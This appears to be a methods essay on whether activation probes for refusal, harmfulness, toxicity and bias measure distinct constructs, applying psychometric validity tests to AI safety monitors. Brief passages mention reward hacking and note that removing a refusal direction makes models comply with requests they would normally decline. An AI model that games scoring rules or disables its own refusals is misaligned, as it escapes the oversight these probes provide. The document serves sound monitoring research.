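# Discriminant validity of activation probes for refusal, harmfulness, toxicity and bias

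## What do activation probes measure, and why does it matter whether they differ?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a language model and predicts a label for the text the model is processing, such as "harmful" or "toxic". Safety teams use probes to watch for misuse because the model already computes these numbers when it runs, so a probe adds almost no computation. Teams usually train a separate probe for each concept they want to monitor. Each probe is named after the labels it was trained on, but training doesn't guarantee that a "toxicity" probe responds to anything different from a "harmfulness" probe. Psychologists, who faced the same problem with questionnaires decades ago, use the term discriminant validity for evidence that a measure of one property is not merely a measure of another, and convergent validity for evidence that different measures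 of one property agree.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as long lists of numbers between the words going into a model and the words coming out. A six-token question passing through a 40-layer model yields 240 activations, so anyone who builds a probe has to choose which to use. For refusal, the usual choice is the decision token, the last token before the model's reply.

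A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and sums the products. With x for the activation and w for the weights, the score is

s(x) = w · x + b

where b is a constant. The vector w is the probe's direction, and if it has length one, w · x is the projection of the activation onto it.

The simplest way to find w is the difference of class means, which is the average activation of the harmful texts minus that of the harmless texts. In an illustrative model with only two numbers per activation, if the harmful texts average (4, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 2), then w is (3, −1). With b at zero, a new text with activation (3, 1) scores 3×3 − 1×1 = 8. The point halfway between the two averages scores 6, so the new text falls on the harmful side.

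Logistic regression instead turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 2 becomes 0.88. It chooses the w and b that make these probabilities fit the labels best. This method can give little weight to a number that differs between the groups but also varies widely within each of them. The difference of means does not account for variation within groups, so the two methods can produce different directions from the same texts.

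Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three harmful texts score 9, 7 and 4, and two harmless texts score 5 and 2. The harmful text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't show why the harmful texts score higher.

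In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire used the difference of means on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a task's scoring rule without doing the task. To test whether the direction stood for a real concept or a spurious correlation, Goodfire looked, among other checks, at the internet passages that activated it most strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to be fast only when someone runs the speed test, an example of gaming a metric that is unrelated to the synthetic code.

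### Steering and sparse autoencoders

A high AUROC shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers use steering, in which they change the activations while the model runs and observe what happens to the output. For a direction w of length one, addition replaces the activation vector x with x + αw, where α sets the strength. Removal replaces x with x − (w · x)w, which leaves no component along w. For example, if x is (3, 1) and w is (1, 0), addition with a strength of 2 gives (5, 1), and removal gives (0, 1).

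*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, reports that researchers found an axis separating a model's usual assistant manner from other characters. When they pushed models along this axis, away from the assistant end, the models took on other personas more readily. In the best-known case of removal, taking out a single refusal direction made chat models comply with requests they would normally decline.

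A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that finds directions without labels. Researchers train it to approximate each activation as a weighted sum of many thousands of learned directions, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, in which nearly all the amounts f are zero for any given text. Each direction with its amount is a feature, and people name it afterwards by reading the texts on which the amount is large. In 2024, for example, Anthropic found a feature in its Claude 3 Sonnet model that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers have to check these names, as they do the names of probes, which they choose before measuring anything.

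### Refusal, harmfulness, toxicity and bias

Refusal is the model's act of declining all or part of a request. Harmfulness is a property of a request or an answer that could hurt someone if acted on. Toxicity is abusive language such as insults, slurs and threats. Bias is unequal treatment of people or groups, or a slant towards one side.

These often occur together. A request for racist abuse is harmful, biased and probably toxic in its wording, and it is likely to draw a refusal. But they also come apart:

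- A polite question about how to culture anthrax is harmful and contains no abuse.
- A model that will not explain how to "kill" a computer process has refused where there was no harm.
- A customer who swears about a late parcel is toxic, and the request for a refund is perfectly harmless.
- A courteous reference letter that credits men with talent and women with diligence is biased without a rude word in it.

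The labels come mostly from public datasets. For harmfulness, researchers often contrast requests that a model should not help with, taken from HarmBench or JailbreakBench, with ordinary instructions from a collection such as Alpaca. Many refusal probes use the same contrast, on the assumption that the model refuses the harmful requests. WildGuardMix instead has separate labels for harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Toxicity labels tend to come from Civil Comments, a set of online comments rated by crowd workers, or from RealToxicityPrompts, which was rated by an automatic scorer. For bias, BBQ contains questions that invite a stereotyped answer, while StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs contain sentences that differ in how stereotyped they are. Each dataset has its own format and topics, and a probe can learn those along with the concept.

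### Probes in production

Google's work on its Gemini models is a detailed public case. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes take residual-stream activations from one layer in the middle of the model, and only for the user's input, never for the reply. The plainest version averages the linear score over all n tokens of the input:

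f = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

This average works badly on long inputs, where a short malicious passage barely changes it among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. It missed 99% of the long attacks in the test set. The researchers selected a design that computes weighted averages within ten-token windows and keeps the highest. That design missed 3%.

They also tested the probe in a cascade with a language-model classifier, a second model prompted to judge the request. The system treats a request as benign if the probe's score falls below a lower threshold and as an attack if it exceeds an upper one. The language model judges the requests in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash deciding about 8% of cases, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. These results come from test sets, and the error bars are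 wide. The findings informed the live deployment that Google reports, which is a set of misuse probes in user-facing Gemini.

Cybersecurity experts assembled benign requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of these and 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, a roughly tenfold difference (calculated here from the published rates). The gap was even larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which flagged 14.1% and 0.3%. Some gap is unsurprising because look-alikes are hard to judge, but a probe score that partly follows the topic of security would also produce one.

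In earlier Anthropic work on low-compute monitors, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information on biological weapons. Because production systems can tolerate very few false alarms, the researchers graded the probes on a version of AUROC that emphasises false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Their better probes performed between two dedicated classifiers that needed about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. A probe needs far less than either because it reuses the main model's activations. Using such a probe as the first stage of a cascade cut compute more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. Nobody had yet attacked these probes directly, which matters because the people they are meant to stop can adapt.

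Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did test a later system against such attacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They put a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran it in shadow mode on real traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe screened every exchange, including the model's replies, and passed about 5.5% of them to a second stage that combined the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. The whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, paid attackers found no method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions.

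By late 2026, probes were an established part of monitoring in at least some laboratories. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists activation probes as Layer 0 of the company's internal monitoring system, followed by a model-based reviewer as Layer 1 and then investigative agents. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a reason for Anthropic to rely more on such methods: newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only the text may catch less.

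### Four alarms, or one

Suppose a team runs four probes, for refusal, harmfulness, toxicity and bias, on 1,000 conversations, and all four flag the same 50 (the numbers are illustrative). Perhaps in each of the 50 a user asked for abuse aimed at an ethnic group and the model declined, so all four properties were present and each probe detected its own. Or perhaps all four probes detect a single general property, such as whether something is wrong in the conversation, and the team has one measurement under four names. The flags would be identical in both cases, and more conversations of the same kind would not help distinguish them. The team needs texts that have some of the properties but not others, such as the polite anthrax question, which the harmfulness probe should flag and the toxicity probe should not.

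People who call two probes "the same" may mean that the angle between their directions is near zero, that texts which score high on one also score high on the other, or that steering along either direction changes the model's behavior in the same way.

If two probes at the same layer and token have the same direction, their scores can differ only by a constant and a scale, and steering along either is the same operation. But two probes can have highly correlated scores without having similar directions. In the earlier model with two numbers per activation, a probe that uses only the first number and a probe that uses only the second have directions at right angles. If the two numbers have a correlation of 0.9 across the test texts, so do the two probes' scores. With a different set of texts, the correlation could vanish even though the directions are unchanged.

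Agreement between two probes' scores does not show that their directions have the same causal effect either. *Probes and Validity*, a set of notes on method, distinguishes information that a probe can decode from information that the model uses. A feature may be decodable even though the output doesn't depend on it, or it may arise too late to affect behavior. Two probes could therefore rank texts almost identically even if removing one direction changes the model's replies and removing the other does not. The claim that refusal and harmfulness are distinct "in the model" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the sense, such as a difference in probe scores or in effects on the output.

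### When the difference matters

Counting conversations by category requires probes that measure different things. If a company reports that toxic conversations fell by a third while biased ones held steady, the comparison is meaningful only if each probe responds to its own category. Distinct probes also help engineers find the cause of an alarm. If the bias score rises after an update only because the model refuses more often, an engineer who responds by adding training data on stereotypes will waste the effort.

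The most serious mistake is probably to treat monitors as independent when they are not. Suppose each of four monitors gives a false alarm on 1% of conversations. If their errors are independent, all four give a false alarm together once in 100 million conversations, so an alarm from all four is close to proof. If the four really measure the same thing, they give a false alarm together once in 100. A team can partly check for independence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) compared how different monitors ranked about 7,000 attempted attacks. The probe's ranking matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' rankings matched each other, although all of them had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. All these monitors targeted the same concept, so the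 result does not show that probes for four different concepts, all on the same activations, would also err independently.

For other purposes, it hardly matters whether the probes differ. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes for a deliberately broad target, any interaction that might lead to significant harm. Such a probe, or the first stage of a cascade, only has to pass the right conversations on to a better judge. If four probes all detect the same general signal, a team with that need can keep the best one and drop the rest.

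## How does psychology test whether two measures capture different things?

To find out whether two probes with different names measure different things, researchers have to compare the probes with each other and with other kinds of measures. Psychologists' methods start from correlations between scores, so researchers can apply these methods to anything that gives each text a number.

### Constructs

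A construct is the unobserved property behind a test, such as anxiety or intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They contrasted construct validation, which is needed when no standard is fully trusted, with a simpler kind in which the tester accepts some outcome as the standard and checks how well the test predicts it. For example, an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test is still useful if it predicts job performance. Grading a probe by its AUROC against a dataset's labels is validation of this simpler kind, because it accepts the labels as an adequate definition of harmfulness.

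Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since an ambitious student would also sweat at the news. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The positive correlations fit anxiety, and the negligible ones make ambition an unlikely explanation. A low correlation can therefore be as informative as a high one if a rival explanation predicts a high one.

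The original standard can also turn out to be worse than the new measure. People first accepted the thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. It then proved more consistent than touch, so people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. Similarly, when a harmfulness probe disagrees with a crowd worker's label, the label may be wrong, but a team needs other evidence before it sides with the probe.

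Cronbach and Meehl placed each construct in a "nomological network", a web of predicted relations with other constructs and with observations. Trochim points out in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that this idea was useful in theory but gave researchers no procedure to follow. Two other psychologists supplied one four years later.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every score depends partly on the property being measured and partly on the procedure used to measure it, which contributes method variance. In one of their examples, a 1937 study measured hunger and thirst in rats with both an activity wheel and an obstruction box. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87, about as highly as each wheel measure correlated with its own retest (0.83 and 0.92). Hunger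 on the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger in the box. A researcher who used only the wheel could not have known whether hunger and thirst were nearly the same drive or whether some rats simply ran more.

The remedy is to measure at least two constructs, each by at least two methods, and to correlate every pair of measures. These correlations form a multitrait-multimethod matrix (MTMM). Suppose a team scores the same 1,000 conversations for refusal and harmfulness, using two probes and two output classifiers, which are separate models that read only the text. All the numbers in this matrix are illustrative.

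| | Refusal probe | Harmfulness probe | Refusal classifier | Harmfulness classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal probe | – | | | |
| Harmfulness probe | 0.65 | – | | |
| Refusal classifier | 0.70 | 0.35 | – | |
| Harmfulness classifier | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | – |

Campbell and Fiske set out four criteria:

1. Two measures of the same construct should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing. Here 0.70 for refusal and 0.60 for harmfulness qualify. This criterion concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity.
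2. Those two values should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither construct nor method. They do, since the latter are 0.40 and 0.35.
3. A measure should correlate more highly with a different method's measure of the same construct than with the same method's measure of a different construct. The refusal probe passes narrowly, with 0.70 against 0.65, and both classifiers pass easily. The harmfulness probe fails, because it correlates 0.60 with the harmfulness classifier and 0.65 with the refusal probe.
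4. The pattern of correlations among the constructs should be the same whichever methods a researcher uses. Two constructs have only one correlation between them, so a team needs a third, such as bias, before there is a pattern to compare.

The matrix also gives a rough idea of the method variance. Refusal and harmfulness correlate 0.65 when probes measure both, and 0.375 on average when a probe measures one and a classifier the other. If the measures are about equally reliable, the difference of 0.275 comes from the method the two probes share, perhaps because they use the same layer or the same format of training texts. When classifiers measure both, the correlation is only 0.075 above the mixed average.

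Failing the third criterion is common. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In the best personality data they could find, on 124 trainee clinical psychologists, trainees' ratings of themselves correlated only 0.31 to 0.46 with their teammates' ratings, even on the most valid traits. The failure in the illustrative matrix therefore suggests that the probes share a lot of method variance, but it doesn't prove that refusal and harmfulness are one construct.

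The criteria work best when the methods are independent. In the study of trainees, the staff had seen the other ratings before making their own, which may be one reason staff and teammates agreed so well. The same problem arises if a team trains a harmfulness probe on labels from the harmfulness classifier and then counts agreement between the probe and the classifier as convergent validity. Shared labels could also explain part of the 0.40 and 0.35 correlations in the matrix. These correlations may reflect a real connection between refusal and harmfulness, or a common source of error in the probes and the classifiers, and the matrix alone can't show which.

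A researcher can use such a matrix to show that a measure overlaps little with measures of particular other constructs, but never that it differs from measures of all others. Campbell and Fiske give the example of social poise, which is probably easy to distinguish from interest in art but should also be distinguished from leadership. Likewise, showing that a harmfulness probe differs from a probe for French would establish little.

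### Jingle and jangle

The matrix can expose two mistakes, which psychologists call the jingle and jangle fallacies. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. The jangle fallacy is assuming that they capture different things because they have different names.

The word-association test and the classmates' ratings are probably a case of jingle, since both were labeled "courtesy" but they hardly correlated. Two refusal probes could have the same problem if one team trains its probe on harmful versus harmless requests and another trains on requests the model declined versus requests it answered. Evidence of convergent validity protects against jingle.

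The classic case of jangle is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. Campbell and Fiske examined three of its subtests, using data that Robert Thorndike published in 1936. The subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but between 0.29 and 0.40 with subtests of a general "mental alertness" test, even where the type of task was different. The data did not support the idea that the test measured a separate social intelligence. Similarly, if a toxicity probe tracked harmfulness measures better than other toxicity measures, the data would not support the idea that it measured toxicity as something separate from harmfulness.

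### Correcting for noise

Random error makes correlations smaller. If two scores are both noisy, they can correlate modestly even though the properties behind them are identical, and a team might take them for distinct measures. In 1904 Charles Spearman published a correction for this effect, which statisticians call attenuation:

corrected r = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation, and r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities, the share of each score's variance that is not noise. If the refusal probe has a reliability of 0.9, the harmfulness probe has a reliability of 0.8, and their observed correlation is 0.65, the corrected correlation is 0.65 / √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.77.

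A larger sample does not remove the need for the correction. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* notes that no increase in the number of observations reduces the gap between the observed and the true correlation. A million conversations would give the team a very precise estimate of the uncorrected correlation, but it would still be about 0.65.

The correction can change whether the harmfulness probe meets the third Campbell-Fiske criterion. If the harmfulness classifier has a reliability of 0.7, its correlation with the probe rises from 0.60 to 0.60 / √0.56, or 0.80. That is above 0.77, so the probe passes. If the classifier's reliability is 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.71 and the probe still fails. Campbell and Fiske warned researchers to judge each correlation in light of the measures' reliabilities.

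Spearman's formula is valid only if the errors in the two scores are unrelated to each other and to the true values. Two probes that read the same activation can easily break this condition. If an odd phrase pushes both scores up, the shared error raises the observed correlation, and the formula enlarges it further. Corrected correlations can exceed 1. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, recommends reporting these as 1.0. He also relays warnings that corrected values are unsuitable for significance tests and that the correction does not improve the measures themselves.

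### Factor models and the rules built on them

A factor model extends the same reasoning to several measures at once. It represents each score as

x = λF + e

where F is an unobserved factor standing for the construct, λ is the measure's loading on it and e is error. If scores and factors all have variance one, λ² is the share of the score's variance that comes from the factor. Two measures of one construct then have a correlation of λ₁λ₂. Two measures of different constructs have a correlation of λ₁λ₂φ, where φ is the correlation between the factors. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies which measure belongs to which factor, and the software estimates the loadings and φ together.

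Fornell and Larcker (1981), in *Evaluating Structural Equation Models with Unobservable Variables and Measurement Error*, warned that the usual chi-square test of such models can improve as the measures get worse. Their own rule for discriminant validity uses the average variance extracted (AVE):

AVE = Σλ² / (Σλ² + Σσ²ₑ)

where σ²ₑ is the error variance of each measure. For standardised scores this is simply the average of λ². Two constructs pass if both their AVEs are larger than φ², the variance that the factors share.

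*An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) shows how requiring the AVE to exceed the squared factor correlation (φ²) can go wrong. If every loading is 0.72, the AVE is 0.52, and two factors that correlate 0.75 fail because φ² is 0.56. If every loading is 0.92, the AVE is 0.85, and two factors that correlate 0.91 pass because φ² is 0.83. The rule therefore rejects the pair that is easier to tell apart. The AVE depends on measurement noise, but the model has already removed that noise from φ², so constructs with noisy measures are likely to fail whether or not they are distinct.

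In 2015, marketing researchers proposed a different statistic, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT):

HTMT = r̄_AB / √(r̄_A × r̄_B)

The numerator is the average correlation between measures of construct A and measures of construct B. In the denominator, r̄_A and r̄_B are the average correlations among measures of the same construct. In the illustrative matrix, the four correlations between refusal and harmfulness measures average 0.4625, and the denominator is √(0.70 × 0.60), or 0.648. The HTMT is therefore 0.71, well under the usual cut-off of 0.85. If the measures of each construct have equal loadings, the pair also passes the Fornell-Larcker rule, because the AVEs are 0.70 and 0.60 and both exceed φ², which is about 0.51.

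Refusal and harmfulness therefore pass both rules even though they failed the third Campbell-Fiske criterion, which compares the correlation of 0.65 between the probes directly with the 0.60 between the harmfulness measures. HTMT averages the 0.65 with three lower values, two of which come from pairs with different methods. The ratio is 0.85 if the numerator includes only the same-method pairs, and 0.58 if it includes only the different-method pairs. The 0.58 suggests that refusal and harmfulness are separable, while the 0.85 suggests that two probes alone separate them poorly. A team that plans to deploy only the probes should pay more attention to the failed criterion than to the overall HTMT of 0.71.

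If the two constructs were the only source of correlation, then under the factor model 0.65 × 0.45 would equal 0.40 × 0.35, because both products contain the same four loadings and φ². The products are 0.29 and 0.14, so no two-factor model with independent errors can reproduce this matrix, and the team would have to add terms for the methods. Researchers generally need at least three constructs and three methods to estimate separate factors for constructs and methods.

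Researchers normally compute HTMT from the items of one questionnaire, which all share a method, so despite its name it is not really a multitrait-multimethod test. Rönkkö and Cho prove that it equals Spearman's correction applied to the summed scores, with reliabilities that assume all items of a construct measure it equally well. In the illustrative matrix, the summed refusal and harmfulness scores correlate 0.56, and the correction raises this to 0.71, the same value as HTMT. When some items are better measures than others, HTMT can be too high. In one set of simulations with a true correlation of 0.80 and loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, HTMT averaged 0.88, while the estimates from confirmatory factor analysis averaged 0.80. *HTMT2* (Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler, 2021) modifies the ratio because few empirical studies meet the assumption of equal loadings.

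Rönkkö and Cho recommend that researchers estimate the correlation φ directly and look at the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval. If that limit is below 0.8, they see no evidence of a problem. They classify the problem as marginal from 0.8 to 0.9, moderate from 0.9 to 1, and severe at 1 or above, because researchers then cannot distinguish the two measures using the data. For a negative correlation, they apply the same cutoffs to its absolute value.

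Researchers can also fit the model twice, once with φ free and once with φ fixed at a chosen value such as 0.9. If fixing it raises the chi-square statistic by more than 3.84, φ differs significantly from that value. Many studies fix φ at 1, but with a large enough sample, even two factors that correlate at 0.98 will then count as distinct. Fixing φ at 1 is therefore a poor choice for probes, which a team can easily run on many thousands of texts.

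Confirmatory factor analysis can give biased estimates when the researcher specifies the wrong model. In the simulations, when one in three measures also reflected the other construct and the fitted model ignored this, the average estimate of a true correlation of 0.70 was 0.82. A harmfulness probe that partly follows refusal would likewise inflate the estimated correlation between harmfulness and refusal if the model ignored that overlap.

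### How high is too high?

In the studies that Rönkkö and Cho reviewed, researchers nearly always treated a correlation above 0.9 as a problem and one below 0.8 as acceptable. They disagreed about correlations between 0.8 and 0.9. One group accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at a corrected correlation of 0.83, while another criticised grit as redundant with conscientiousness at 0.84. Conclusions about the same two constructs can also differ between studies. Researchers diagnosed a problem in one study, where job satisfaction and commitment to one's employer correlated at 0.91, but not in another, where the correlation was 0.78.

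Some methodologists have used simulations to defend a cut-off of 0.85. Rönkkö and Cho reply that such results largely reflect the conditions chosen for the simulation, and that a field can only settle on a cut-off by agreement. They offer their own classes as guidelines that researchers may adjust. Adjustable guidelines seem right for interpreting results, but a fixed limit is also useful in practice, because a team that writes one down before seeing the data can't change it afterwards to make a favoured probe pass.

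A correlation cut-off alone cannot show whether two measures capture different things, because distinct constructs can correlate almost perfectly. Biological sex and gender identity, for example, may correlate above 0.99 in a population, but they are a biological and a psychological property with different causes and consequences. The sample can also create the correlation. If a researcher recruits only blond men and dark-haired women, the data cannot separate hair colour from gender, although the two are virtually unrelated in the wider population. Similarly, refusal and harmfulness cannot be separated using a set of prompts in which the model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one.

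Two measures can also have a low correlation even though they capture the same thing. Rönkkö and Cho imagine two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below, each showing zero when the temperature is out of its range. Their readings correlate at only about 0.45. Two harmfulness probes could behave like this if one separated harmless requests from mildly harmful ones and the other separated mildly harmful requests from severely harmful ones.

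### From people to prompts

To apply any of these tests to activations, a team has to decide what corresponds to the people, traits, methods and items in a psychological study.

| In psychology | With activation probes |
|---|---|
| Person | One text, processed by one model |
| Trait or construct | A property such as harmfulness |
| Method | A way of obtaining the score, such as a probe, an output classifier or a human rating |
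| Item | One of several near-equivalent measurements, such as scores for paraphrases of a text or scores from probes trained on different samples |
| Reliability | Agreement among those near-equivalent measurements |

The "persons" in the first row can be any units that differ from one another on the properties of interest, which is all the correlations require. In the hunger study, they were rats.

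Items need more care. A linear probe adds up thousands of weighted numbers, much as a questionnaire adds up answers, so it is tempting to treat each number in the activation as an item. But a psychologist writes every item on an anxiety scale to measure anxiety, and nobody designed the individual numbers to measure harmfulness. Their average correlation would make a meaningless denominator for HTMT. Paraphrases and retrained probes are better candidates. Simply repeating the measurement is no use, because a probe normally gives the same text the same score every time. That agreement would suggest a perfect reliability, even if the score changed completely with a new wording or a new training sample. (The reliability of a probe's direction is a separate matter from the reliability of its scores.)

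What counts as a method depends on what the team wants to know. Campbell and Fiske rearranged the social intelligence data so that memory, comprehension and vocabulary became the traits, and social and abstract content became the methods. The correlations stayed the same, but those that had been evidence of convergence became evidence of shared method. Similarly, the difference between weapons questions and fraud questions is method variance for a team that wants a general harmfulness probe, but it is the construct itself for a team that wants to count weapons questions.

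In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) apply the multitrait-multimethod idea to language model outputs. They treat changes to the prompt, such as paraphrase or translation, as the methods, and split any observed change in output into a trait part, a method part and random error. If the output changed a lot under translation but not under paraphrase, that would suggest an effect of the method rather than a generally unstable model. However, a Campbell-Fiske comparison needs every method applied to every trait, and their classification pairs each kind of prompt change with only one trait. It therefore mainly provides terms for describing such a study.

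The choice of texts affects the correlations between probes as much as the choice of people affects correlations in psychology. Researchers often test probes on equal numbers of plainly harmful and plainly harmless prompts. Suppose two probes are uncorrelated within each group, but on both probes the harmful prompts average four within-group standard deviations higher than the harmless ones. Across all the prompts, the two probes correlate 0.80. Any two probes that separate the groups well will look similar on such a test, whatever else they respond to, so a team should also report the correlations within each group.

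Finally, the unit of analysis can be a text, a model or a training checkpoint (a version of a model saved partway through training). A team can correlate scores across prompts within one model, or average the scores for each model or checkpoint and correlate the averages. These correlations can differ widely, as they do in people. Faster typists may make fewer errors than slower ones, even though any one typist makes more errors when hurrying.

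Suppose refusal and harmfulness scores correlate 0.8 across prompts at every checkpoint. If safety training raises the average refusal score while the average harmfulness score only drifts at random, the two averages will barely correlate across checkpoints. Conversely, scores from two probes may be unrelated across prompts, but if training steadily raises both averages, the averages will correlate almost perfectly across checkpoints.

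To tell whether two probes flag different conversations, a team needs the correlation between their scores across prompts. To chart how a model's toxicity and bias change from one release to the next, the team needs the correlation across checkpoints, which is harder to estimate. An observed correlation of 0.70 across 1,000 independent prompts has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.73. Across eight independent models, the interval is about zero to 0.94. Successive checkpoints of one model are not independent, so eight of them provide even less information. The team must also decide whether to keep the original probe or retrain it at each checkpoint, since further training of the model can change what the original probe responds to.

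## What can the angle between two directions show?

To fill in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a team has to run its probes on a set of texts. Many interpretability papers compare the probes' directions instead, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁ · w₂ / (|w₁| |w₂|)

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of probe for each of three behaviors and treats cosines well below 1 as a sign of "genuinely different directions". Such cosines do show that the directions differ geometrically, but two different directions can still produce nearly the same scores.

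### Cosine and correlation

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations over some set of texts. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number in the activation, and its other entries hold the covariances between pairs of numbers. The scores of two linear probes then have the covariance w₁ᵀΣw₂, and their correlation is

r = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

This equals the cosine for every pair of directions only if all the numbers in the activation have the same variance and are uncorrelated with each other. Real activations are far from meeting these conditions, and two illustrative cases show how much that matters.

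The first is the earlier example, in which an activation has two numbers and each of the two probes uses a different one. With w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], the cosine between the probe directions is 0, but the correlation between their scores is 0.8.

Suppose the two numbers don't correlate and have variances of 1 and 100, and the probes are w₁ = (1, 0.1) and w₂ = (1, −0.1). The dot product is 0.99 and each squared length is 1.01, so the cosine is 0.98. But the covariance of the scores is 1 × 1 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.1) × 100 = 0, so the scores don't correlate. The second number's standard deviation is ten times the first's, so weights of ±0.1 on the second number affect the scores as much as weights of 1 on the first.

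In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found the first kind of mismatch in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes to separate true from false statements in several domains and tested each probe on the other domains. Most pairs of probes had cosines near zero. Yet the probe for definitions ("a triangle has three sides") separated true from false empirical statements with an AUROC of 0.99, while the probe for sycophantic lies reached only 0.60 on definitions. The researchers then calculated a "Mahalanobis cosine", which is the correlation r above with Σ taken from the test texts. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

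The 98% is a little less impressive because a probe trained on the test domain separates that domain almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate with it must also come close to the labels. But the explanation for the ordinary cosine's weak result seems right. The activations contain 8,192 numbers but vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. A probe's weights in the remaining directions hardly affect its scores, but they count fully in the cosine, where they act mostly as noise.

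Training choices can also change a cosine. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that the cosines between learned vectors are not unique in some simple linear models, and that in others they depend on the penalty that keeps the weights small.

The cosine does describe the immediate effect of steering exactly. Adding αw₂ to an activation changes the first probe's score by α(w₁ · w₂), which is α times the cosine if both directions have length one. This change does not depend on Σ, because steering adds the same vector to the activation in every text. In the first example, steering along one axis leaves the other probe's score unchanged, although the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 without steering.

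Even this holds only at the layer where the researcher intervenes. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), removing one of two orthogonal refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. Two vectors can also be nearly orthogonal but have similar effects on behavior. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines no larger than 0.04 between steering vectors found by optimization and those found by difference of means, although the two kinds worked about equally well.

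### The shared baseline

Researchers often build several directions by subtracting the same ordinary texts, such as Alpaca instructions, from different sets of concept texts. This alone makes the directions similar. Let a and b be the average activations for two concepts and c the average for the baseline. Suppose all three are at right angles to one another and have the same length L, so a and b are unrelated. Then

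(a − c) · (b − c) = a·b − a·c − b·c + c·c = L²

Each difference has a squared length of 2L², so the cosine is L² / 2L² = 0.5. If the baseline vector is k times as long as the other two, the cosine is k² / (1 + k²), which is 0.8 for k = 2. Adding the same component to all three averages does not change the cosine, because the component cancels in the subtraction.

The 0.5 is calculated correctly. Both probes give low scores to texts that resemble the baseline, so their scores will also correlate on a test set with many such texts. But neither the 0.5 nor that correlation shows that the two concepts are related.

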